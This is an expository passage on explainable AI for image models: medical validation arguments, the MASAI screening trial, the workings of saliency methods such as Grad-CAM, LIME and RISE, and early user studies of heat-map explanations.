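The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding explanations from diagnostic networks holds them to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium to people with bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. They were justified in prescribing both drugs because they had evidence that patients improved.

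London also holds that a good explanation can mislead. Many medical treatments have made sense in theory and failed in trials. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, for example, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Only the trial showed that the drugs were killing people. If theories that experts had examined for years could be this wrong, a doctor has little reason to trust a diagnosis just because a saliency map highlights a plausible part of the image.

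Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply a similar argument to heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Even the brightest part of a map for pneumonia contains both relevant and irrelevant detail, so the doctor has to guess which detail the network used. People tend to assume that it used what they would have used. The map may also be unfaithful to the network, so when it looks wrong, the doctor can't tell whether the network has failed or only the map. Either may still be wrong even when the map looks right.

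They conclude that current explanations can't show that an individual patient's diagnosis is correct, and that doctors and regulators should rely on thorough validation in many different groups of patients. They think developers can still use the methods to look for faults across many cases, where an occasional misleading map matters less. Oakden-Rayner had direct experience of validation, having led the work that exposed the chest-drain problem.

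Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have since taken up the argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They call for experts to verify and certify AI systems instead of explaining them after the fact. To verify a system, qualified experts would systematically test its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Like Lee and See, they separate trust from reliance, and they argue that reliance can rest on consistent performance alone. Ghassemi is one of the paper's roughly fifty contributors, so it is not entirely independent support for the argument.

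Afroogh and colleagues base their argument against post-hoc explanation on a point Rudin also made, that a completely faithful account of a black box would leave nothing to explain. They argue that any other account is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is not enough to reject saliency maps. A map can correctly show that a side marker raised the score while leaving out almost everything else about the network, and that may be all an engineer needs. The argument is stronger against using explanations to give users confidence in a system, which is the use they mainly have in mind. They accept that explanation methods can help with debugging.

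### A trial of more than 100,000 women

Supporters of testing can now cite a randomised trial, MASAI, which assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

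Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, so they include tumours that screening missed.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
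|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the software, radiologists found 76 more cancers while doing 44 per cent fewer readings, and they raised no larger share of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show only that the rate was not more than 20 per cent higher, and they did. Some of the 76 extra cancers may have grown too slowly to cause harm, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die with AI screening.

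MASAI is still much better evidence than test accuracy on stored images. It measured what happened when radiologists used the software on real patients, so any over-reliance on it affected the results. The trial didn't require anyone to explain the software's scores, though radiologists did see marks on suspicious areas of high-scoring mammograms. Because it compared screening that used the software, marks included, with standard screening, it can't show how much the marks contributed.

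### What a trial leaves out

MASAI covered one screening programme, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. A shortcut tied to that make could help the software in Sweden and fail in a hospital with different equipment, just as the pneumonia networks did worse on X-rays from Indiana. Drugs have a similar problem, since they may work differently in patients unlike those in the trial, but a hospital's new scanner doesn't change how a drug works. London's comparison with drugs therefore supports repeating the tests whenever the images or the software change, which costs more than one trial.

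A good average can also hide a fault that affects a small group within the trial itself. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women in the AI group, about 530 women, had a feature that made the software useless for them. At the trial's overall rate, about four of them would have cancer. If screening missed all four, the share of cancers found would fall by less than one percentage point, and nobody would notice. Researchers can compare results for a particular group only if they think of it in advance. Saliency maps can sometimes suggest one, as they did with the side markers.

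The argument for testing is strongest for professionals and regulators, because both need to know how often a system is right. It is much weaker for CK, the applicant refused by a phone operator. Even if the credit agency had proved that its scores predicted unpaid bills with 95 per cent accuracy, she would not have known whether it had used the wrong address or why its own account of her credit contradicted the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they contest it. CK's case also differs from that of a drug that works for unknown reasons, because the operator exercised power over her when it turned her down.

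Patients have complaints of this kind too. About one in five of the cancers in MASAI's AI group were found only after a clear screening result. A woman with one of these cancers can't learn from the trial whether anybody made a mistake in her case. She would probably want to know what score the software gave her mammogram, whether one radiologist or two read it, and whether another radiologist can see the tumour on it now. The hospital could answer the first two questions from its records and the third by asking a radiologist to look again. A heat map of the old mammogram would add little, since it might be blank where the software missed the tumour.

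## How saliency maps are computed

There are many ways to compute a saliency map, and they can give quite different pictures for the same image and network. Most belong to one of three families. Gradient methods measure how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Feature-map methods combine the responses in one of the network's late layers. Perturbation methods cover parts of the image and run the network again.

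### The gradient of a class score

The method of Simonyan and colleagues starts with a photograph, a trained network and a class, such as "dog". It computes the derivative of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel value, which is how much the score changes per unit of a very small change in that value. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the derivative is 0.2. Together, these derivatives make up the gradient.

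Software can compute the whole gradient by backpropagation, which is also used to adjust a network's weights during training, so there is no need to change the 150,528 input values one at a time. Backpropagation starts at the score and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by the weights at each layer. Where a ReLU gave zero, the derivative is also zero, so nothing passes back through it. At a max-pooling step, the gradient passes back only to the position that had the largest response.

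Each pixel ends up with three derivatives, one per colour. The map ignores their signs and shows the largest:

M(i, j) = max over the three colours of |∂S(c) / ∂x(i, j, colour)|

Let S(c) be the score for class c, and x(i, j, colour) the value of one colour at row i and column j. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute derivative of S(c) with respect to its three colour values, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5. Computing the whole map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

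Ignoring the signs of the derivatives loses information, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that it gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. Their explanation is that the sign depends on the background. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, while brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it stand out less, so derivatives for the same class can have either sign.

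Whoever draws the map must also choose how to assign colours to values, and this choice can make maps of the same values look different. A few pixels usually have much larger derivatives than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

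A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a function's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, its derivative at x = 2 is 0. A gradient map would give x no importance there, although lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. A network's probability saturates in a similar way as it approaches 1. If a photograph already contains overwhelming evidence for "dog", a slightly sharper ear barely raises the probability.

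Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline, an image meant to contain no information. The software blends from the baseline to the image in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel and the baseline:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, with α from 0 to 1

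In this formula, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the image.

For the function f, take x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The derivative is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so its average is 0.5. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline, which gives x a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is the full change in output, f(2) − f(0), whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0. For an image, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the network's output for the image minus its output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

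A computer can only approximate the average. With five equal steps, it would compute the derivative of f at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, find that it is 1 at two of these points, and get 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps, it would get 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent, and they recommend checking that the values add up as they should.

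The values can be negative, and keeping the sign sometimes reveals more than an unsigned map would. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, and concluded that the network was relying on the lesion's boundary.

Integrated Gradients doesn't show how inputs work together. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs outputs 1 when the inputs are 1 and 3. With a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients credits all of the output to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. But setting the other input to 0 would also have reduced the output to 0. An alternative called the Shapley value switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each.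 It gives both inputs 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

### The baseline problem

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a model's output for an image and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the explanation. If the baseline for f were 1 instead of 0, the attribution for an input of 2 would be 0, because f(1) and f(2) are the same.

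Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores close to zero for the class. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could make tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope until it scored zero for "elephant", and a map computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. Random noise would also contain no objects, but they expect black to give cleaner edges on the map.

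A black baseline works badly for dark objects because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues point out that methods which multiply by the pixel value in this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network identified the ball correctly. This could also affect chest X-rays, where air looks dark. A map computed with a black baseline might give little weight to the dark area of a pneumothorax, however much the network relied on it.

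Integrated Gradients assigns no importance to pixels that match its baseline, so a white baseline would miss white objects and a grey one would miss grey objects. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. A map made with Integrated Gradients is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker states the baseline.

### Less speckle and sharper outlines

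Gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network's answer stayed correct. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph several times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

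M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), summed over n copies

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged the results by eye. They accepted that the speckle in unsmoothed maps might correctly reflect what the network does, in which case SmoothGrad would be removing accurate information.

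Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced another modification, guided backpropagation, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Ordinary backpropagation blocks a value at a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the value coming back is negative (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). Suppose three ReLUs receive inputs of 3, −1 and 2 on the forward pass, and values of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.6, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0.

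Guided backpropagation gives sharp, attractive outlines, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "tiger cat" looked almost the same as the map for "boxer", the dog's breed. Someone who saw only one of these maps would probably take it as evidence about that class.

### Class activation mapping

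Feature-map methods usually separate cat from dog better. They use the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of an animal, but each response still corresponds to a position in the image.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, the computer averages each of the last feature maps over all positions and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

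S(c) = Σ w(k) × average of A(k), summed over all feature maps k

The last step of the network averages each feature map A(k) over all positions, multiplies each average by the weight w(k) that connects it to the class, and adds the results to get the class score. Class activation mapping (CAM) applies the same weights before averaging, so the saliency map is Σ w(k) × A(k). The map is bright where several highly weighted feature maps respond strongly. Its average over all positions equals the class score, apart from any constant the network adds, so the map accounts for how the last step computes the score from the feature maps.

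Most networks don't end this way, so their developers would have to replace the final layers and retrain the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that after this change VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, gave the wrong top answer for 33.4 per cent of test photographs, up from 30.4 per cent. The map would also explain the modified network instead of the original one.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to avoid this modification by using gradients in place of the weights. The network first processes the image as usual. Backpropagation then goes from the class score back to the last convolutional layer, but no further, and gives a derivative for every position in every feature map. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives in each feature map to get one weight:

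α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S(c) / ∂A(k, i, j), summed over all Z positions

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero:

Map = ReLU(Σ α(k) × A(k)), summed over all feature maps k

Suppose the class is "wolf" and the last layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. The first, A1, responds to grey fur in the top left corner, and the second, A2, responds to a dog collar in the bottom right:

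A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]
A2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

If the derivatives for A1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, they average 0.5. Let the average for A2 be −0.25, because a collar lowers the "wolf" score. The weighted sum is

0.5 × A1 − 0.25 × A2 = [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]],

and after ReLU the map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The collar counted against "wolf", but on the finished map its corner looks exactly like the two corners where neither filter responded.

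Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU to remove negative values because they want to show what supports the class, and they argue that the negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object and located it less accurately. Removing negative values makes sense for finding objects, but a doctor may also want to see the evidence against a diagnosis.

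Averaging the derivatives also discards information. In the example, the derivative at the position of the fur was 0.8, but Grad-CAM used 0.5 everywhere. A feature map that raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another gets a weight of zero and disappears from the picture.

### From 196 numbers to a picture

VGG's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so Grad-CAM produces 196 numbers for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. To lay them over the photograph, software enlarges the grid, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with values that change gradually from one grid point to the next. If one grid point has the value 2 and its neighbour has 0, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 1.5, and one halfway gets 1.

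The smooth edges of a heat map come from enlarging a coarse grid of responses to the size of the photograph, so they do not show where the evidence stops. The grid points are about 16 pixels apart, but each response depends on a much larger area of the photograph, because every layer combines neighbouring responses from the layer before. Evidence from outside a bright spot may therefore have contributed to it.

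An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps distinguished classes less well. They instead proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes and left out the dog. It is easy to over-interpret, because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which gave nearly the same picture for "boxer" as for "tiger cat".

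Grad-CAM can start from any output for which software can compute a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it to explain single words in image captions and answers to questions about images.

### Covering part of the image

Perturbation methods don't need gradients or feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The saliency map shows how far the probability falls when the square covers each place:

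Importance of a region = F(original image) − F(image with the region covered)

One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to writing on the car, but covering a wheel affected the answer most. A strong response in a feature map therefore doesn't show that it mattered much to the result.

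Suppose a network assigns a 0.90 probability to "wolf" for a photograph of an animal in snow. Covering the snow lowers the probability to 0.30, while covering only the animal lowers it to 0.85. Each region's importance is the drop in probability, which is 0.60 for the snow and 0.05 for the animal. If this result is reliable, the network relied mostly on the background, even though its answer may have been correct.

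Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If there is snow on both sides of the animal and either side is enough for the network to predict "wolf", covering only one side changes nothing, so both sides look unimportant. A larger square would solve this but make the map coarser.

### Why covered images are a problem

Ordinary training sets contain few photographs with a large grey rectangle where the snow should be, so training has done little to determine the network's output for such a picture. The score may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.30 because the snow was missing, because the rectangle was there, or both. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can drop simply because an altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

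The shape of the covering can create false evidence. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon". Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but they note that a good classifier can often recover a small blurred area from what surrounds it. The score might then stay the same, making the region seem unimportant when it isn't.

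Pasting grass over the snow would look more natural than a grey rectangle, but the result would then depend on how the network responds to grass. Covering an equally large area elsewhere is a useful check. If a grey rectangle over the sky barely changes the score, the rectangle alone is less likely to explain the fall to 0.30. DeGrave and colleagues similarly checked that swapping side markers had more effect than swapping random patches.

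Developers can also include partly covered images in training, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their 2013 network by blanking out random parts of the photographs. But most people who need an explanation have to work with a network that someone else trained.

### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to find that their religion classifier relied on "Posting" and other irrelevant words, also works for images. It divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then creates many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible.

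The formula, g, adds up one weight for each visible superpixel and usually a constant. LIME chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))², summed over all altered copies z

π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula has to be most accurate close to the photograph in question. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate it as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ determines how quickly the influence of distant copies fades.

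The wolf photograph can serve as a small example, with the snow and the animal as its only two superpixels. Suppose the score falls to 0.05 when both are covered. If the original has a π of 1, each copy with one superpixel covered has 0.5, and the copy with both covered has 0.25, the best formula is roughly

g = 0.14 + 0.67 × (snow visible) + 0.12 × (animal visible).

With equal values of π, the weights would be 0.70 and 0.15. Even for the original photograph, the formula predicts 0.92 instead of 0.90, because the effects of snow and animal don't simply add up. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of error and reporting it to the user.

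For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the 10 most influential superpixels and greyed out the rest. The result is easy to read, but it depends on how the software divided the image into superpixels. It also cannot express some reasons. They give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tone covers the whole image, so no set of superpixels can explain the label.

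### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, doesn't need superpixels. It creates thousands of random masks, each starting as a grid of 7 by 7 cells that are on or off with equal probability. Software enlarges each mask smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the photograph by the mask leaves some regions visible and darkens others to black. The saliency map is the average of all the masks, weighted by the network's output for each:

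S(pixel) = (1 / (E[M] × N)) × Σ F(image × M(n)) × M(n, pixel), summed over N masks

M(n, pixel) is 1 if mask n leaves the pixel fully visible and 0 if it blacks the pixel out. E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 here. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the smoothing of the masks, the pixel's saliency score is the network's mean output over the masked images where the pixel is visible.

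In the wolf example, assuming black patches affect the score as grey ones did, the snow gets the mean of 0.90 and 0.85, which is 0.875, and the animal gets the mean of 0.90 and 0.30, which is 0.60. A pixel with no influence would get the mean of all four scores, 0.525. The animal is only slightly above that, so its 0.60 doesn't mean that it was important. The colours on a RISE map show which regions matter more than others, and the lowest colour need not stand for zero.

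Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to explain why a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which the network may have mistaken for a cow because its training data contained few black sheep. They also found that some maps were noisy, especially when the objects varied in size, because even thousands of random masks are a small sample of the possible ones.

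### Cost and access

RISE and LIME run the network many times for each map. The figures below for occlusion and LIME are the settings Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare methods. Their occluding square was 64 by 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time and stayed within the photograph.

| Method | What it uses from the network | Computation for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Gradients | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
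| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 runs and backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 runs and backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | 1 run and part of a backward pass |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | About 440 runs |
| LIME | Outputs only | 1,000 runs |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 runs for VGG-16, 8,000 for the deeper ResNet50 |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain a network's prediction for one photograph with LIME. Newer hardware is faster, but running the network thousands of times for every frame from a car's camera is still impractical.

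Perturbation methods suit people who cannot inspect a network's internals. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) notes that one such method, RISE, can explain any vision model because it doesn't need access to the model's internal structure. A court-appointed expert could therefore use it without seeing the weights.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others, using several sets of attention weights, or "heads", in parallel.

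A vision transformer computes a list of values for each patch and keeps the patches in order, so researchers can arrange the lists in a grid and treat them like feature maps. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, apply Grad-CAM and related methods to values from the last block of ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, gives a grid of 14 by 14. But by the last block, attention has mixed information from the whole image, so a bright patch doesn't necessarily mean the evidence was in that patch.

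Other methods use the attention weights directly. A large weight alone doesn't show that a patch affected the output, as Kim and Canny found with their driving network, so many of them also use gradients. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) write several of these methods in a common notation. LeGrad, published in 2025, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights and averages it over all heads and layers. The older CheferCAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and then combines the layers by matrix multiplication. As in Grad-CAM, removing negative products hides evidence against the class.

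Perturbation methods work on transformers without adaptation, but researchers still have to decide which parts of the image to cover. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that pixels, superpixels and patches show where the evidence is without describing it. Their method, MorphoSHAP, divides the image into nested light and dark shapes and labels each by size and geometry, for example as a small circle or a large elongated structure. It then estimates each shape's Shapley value by hiding shapes in many combinations.

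For the wolf photograph, making the snow visible adds 0.80 to the score if the animal is hidden and 0.60 if it isn't, so the snow's Shapley value is the average, 0.70. Making the animal visible adds 0.25 if the snow is hidden and 0.05 if it isn't, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the original score and the score with both hidden. With 50 shapes, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of hidden and visible shapes, so the software tests only a sample.

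MorphoSHAP can summarise its result in a sentence, such as "a large elongated structure supports the prediction". The structure might be a wolf's tail or a fence post, so a person still has to look at the picture. MorphoSHAP also replaces hidden shapes with grey, so the model still has to classify unfamiliar images.

### Asking for a cat and getting a dog

Models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text, don't need a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns the picture and the text into lists of numbers called embeddings and scores the match by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A user can therefore request a saliency map for any word, including the name of something that isn't in the picture.

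Bilgiç and colleagues found that maps for "cat" can highlight a dog. They attribute this to the overlap between the embeddings of the two words. If a map depends linearly on the text embedding, then

Map("cat") = cos θ × Map("dog") + remainder,

where cos θ is the similarity between the words and the remainder comes from the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". If the similarity is 0.6 and the "dog" map has a value of 1 on the dog, the "cat" map starts with 0.6 there, and the remainder may raise or lower it. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the names of 1,000 classes of objects and found an average similarity of 0.59. No pair had a similarity of zero.

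The equation holds only approximately for some of the tested methods. CheferCAM, for example, sets negative products to zero and multiplies layers together, and neither step is linear.

Their solution, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, takes the embedding of "cat", removes the parts it shares with selected related words, and computes the map from what is left. They tested it on nine combinations of method and model, including maps for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used AUROC to measure how well the maps ranked objects in the picture above absent ones. With the projection, average AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The gain was largest for AttentionCAM, which uses only the last layer's attention. Its AUROC on CLIP rose from 0.53 to 0.68, while LeGrad's rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

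The original saliency map for "cat" may have been faithful even though it highlighted a dog, which Bilgiç and colleagues call a hallucination. If the dog raised CLIP's score for "cat", a map of that score should highlight it. The corrected map explains a score computed from an altered embedding, which CLIP did not use when it compared the picture with the word "cat".

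## Why heat maps became the usual explanation

A developer with a trained network can usually get a saliency map from it the same day. Most other explanations take more work, which is a major reason maps became the usual choice, even though a given map can be hard to interpret.

### No retraining and no new labels

Selvaraju and colleagues made convenience a central argument for Grad-CAM. They described CAM as giving up performance for transparency, since developers usually have to rebuild and retrain the network to use it. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy.

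Grad-CAM's maps also located objects about as well as CAM's did. In one test, software drew a box around the largest bright area of each map, and a result counted as an error if either the network's top answer or the box didn't match the correct one. The error rate was 56.5 per cent with Grad-CAM and 57.2 per cent with CAM. When each network could give five answers, CAM did slightly better, with an error rate of 45.1 per cent compared with 46.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. Both networks had learned only from the name of the object in each photograph, so nobody had to outline thousands of objects by hand.

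Speed helped too, since a Grad-CAM map usually takes less than a second to compute on current hardware. The method also works on networks that do other tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one network the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. People can follow this example without knowing what a gradient is. The researchers also published their code and an online demonstration, so others could try the method on their own pictures.

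The researchers considered a visual explanation good if it picked out the right class of object and showed fine detail. A viewer can judge both by looking at the map, but can't see whether the map is faithful to the model, so the researchers had to test that separately.

### Money and common problems from DARPA

In 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding a large programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha describe its goal in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* as AI systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. The programme manager's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list eleven teams building such systems and another studying the psychology of explanation.

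One team, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, included two of Grad-CAM's inventors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, and planned to use the method to answer questions about pictures. Another, led by the University of California, Berkeley, included Kate Saenko, who later helped develop RISE, and John Canny, who worked on the driving network with built-in attention. Grad-CAM is older than DARPA's programme, but the programme gave researchers money and common problems to work on, and made explanation a respectable goal for people who built deep networks.

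DARPA did not ask for heat maps in particular. Gunning lists six questions that a user might have:

- Why did the system do that?
- Why didn't it do something else?
- When does it succeed?
- When does it fail?
- When can I trust it?
- How do I correct an error?

A saliency map partly answers the first question and may give hints about some of the others. The Raytheon BBN team planned to combine pictures with written statements, similar cases and arguments against the alternative answers. DARPA wanted to measure both whether users liked the explanations and whether the explanations improved their decisions.

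### Ten pictures of wolves and huskies

An early experiment with LIME shows why such pictures were persuasive. To make a deliberately bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there wasn't, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

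The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but in the other two the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

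| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the researchers had planted a fault that was easy to see. Twelve students had suspected the snow before they saw LIME's explanations, and snow is clearly irrelevant to whether an animal is a husky or a wolf. It would be much harder to recognise that a model was relying on how a hospital processes its X-rays. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they looked again.

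The fall in trust is harder to interpret than the mentions of snow, because the students never saw a good classifier. If LIME's pictures made people suspicious of every model, the experiment would have given the same result. To show that explanations produce appropriate trust, the researchers would also have needed to show that students kept trusting a good classifier after seeing its explanations.

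Another of their experiments, which used text instead of pictures, measured something more useful, whether people could use explanations to improve a classifier. Online workers looked at the words that influenced the faulty religion classifier and marked those it should ignore. The researchers deleted these words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier did much better on web pages the workers had never seen. Such repairs are easier with text, because deleting "Posting" from every message is simpler than removing snow from photographs.

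### Choosing between two objects and two networks

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version of their method, in two experiments with online workers. In one, they chose photographs of two kinds of object and computed maps for each kind. They showed the maps to 43 workers and asked which kind of object each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation.

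In a shorter paper, Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the workers chose between the two objects in the photograph, so guessing would be right about half the time. Guided Grad-CAM therefore beat guessing by only about 11 percentage points, and guided backpropagation did worse than guessing. An older method, deconvolution, scored 53.33 per cent, which makes the improvement look even smaller. The experiment also tested only whether people could tell which class a map was for, which they could do even if the map was unfaithful to the network.

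In the other experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. VGG-16 was more accurate, with an average precision of 79.09 against 69.20, but the researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from 2 (VGG-16 clearly better) to −2 (AlexNet clearly better). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

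People could pick out the better network from its maps even when both networks gave the same answer, but they could do this nearly as well with the older method. Because every answer was right, the experiment couldn't test whether maps help people catch a wrong one. Later studies tested this. Neither experiment included the Grad-CAM heat map without the added detail.

Maps can make wrong answers look more reasonable. Inception labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that such an explanation increases trust by showing that the network is not behaving unreasonably. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly pointed to the foreground to explain why VGG-16 labelled a volcano "sandbar". An engineer may be glad to know that a mistake was understandable, but a user who trusts the network more after seeing such an explanation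 is close to over-reliance.

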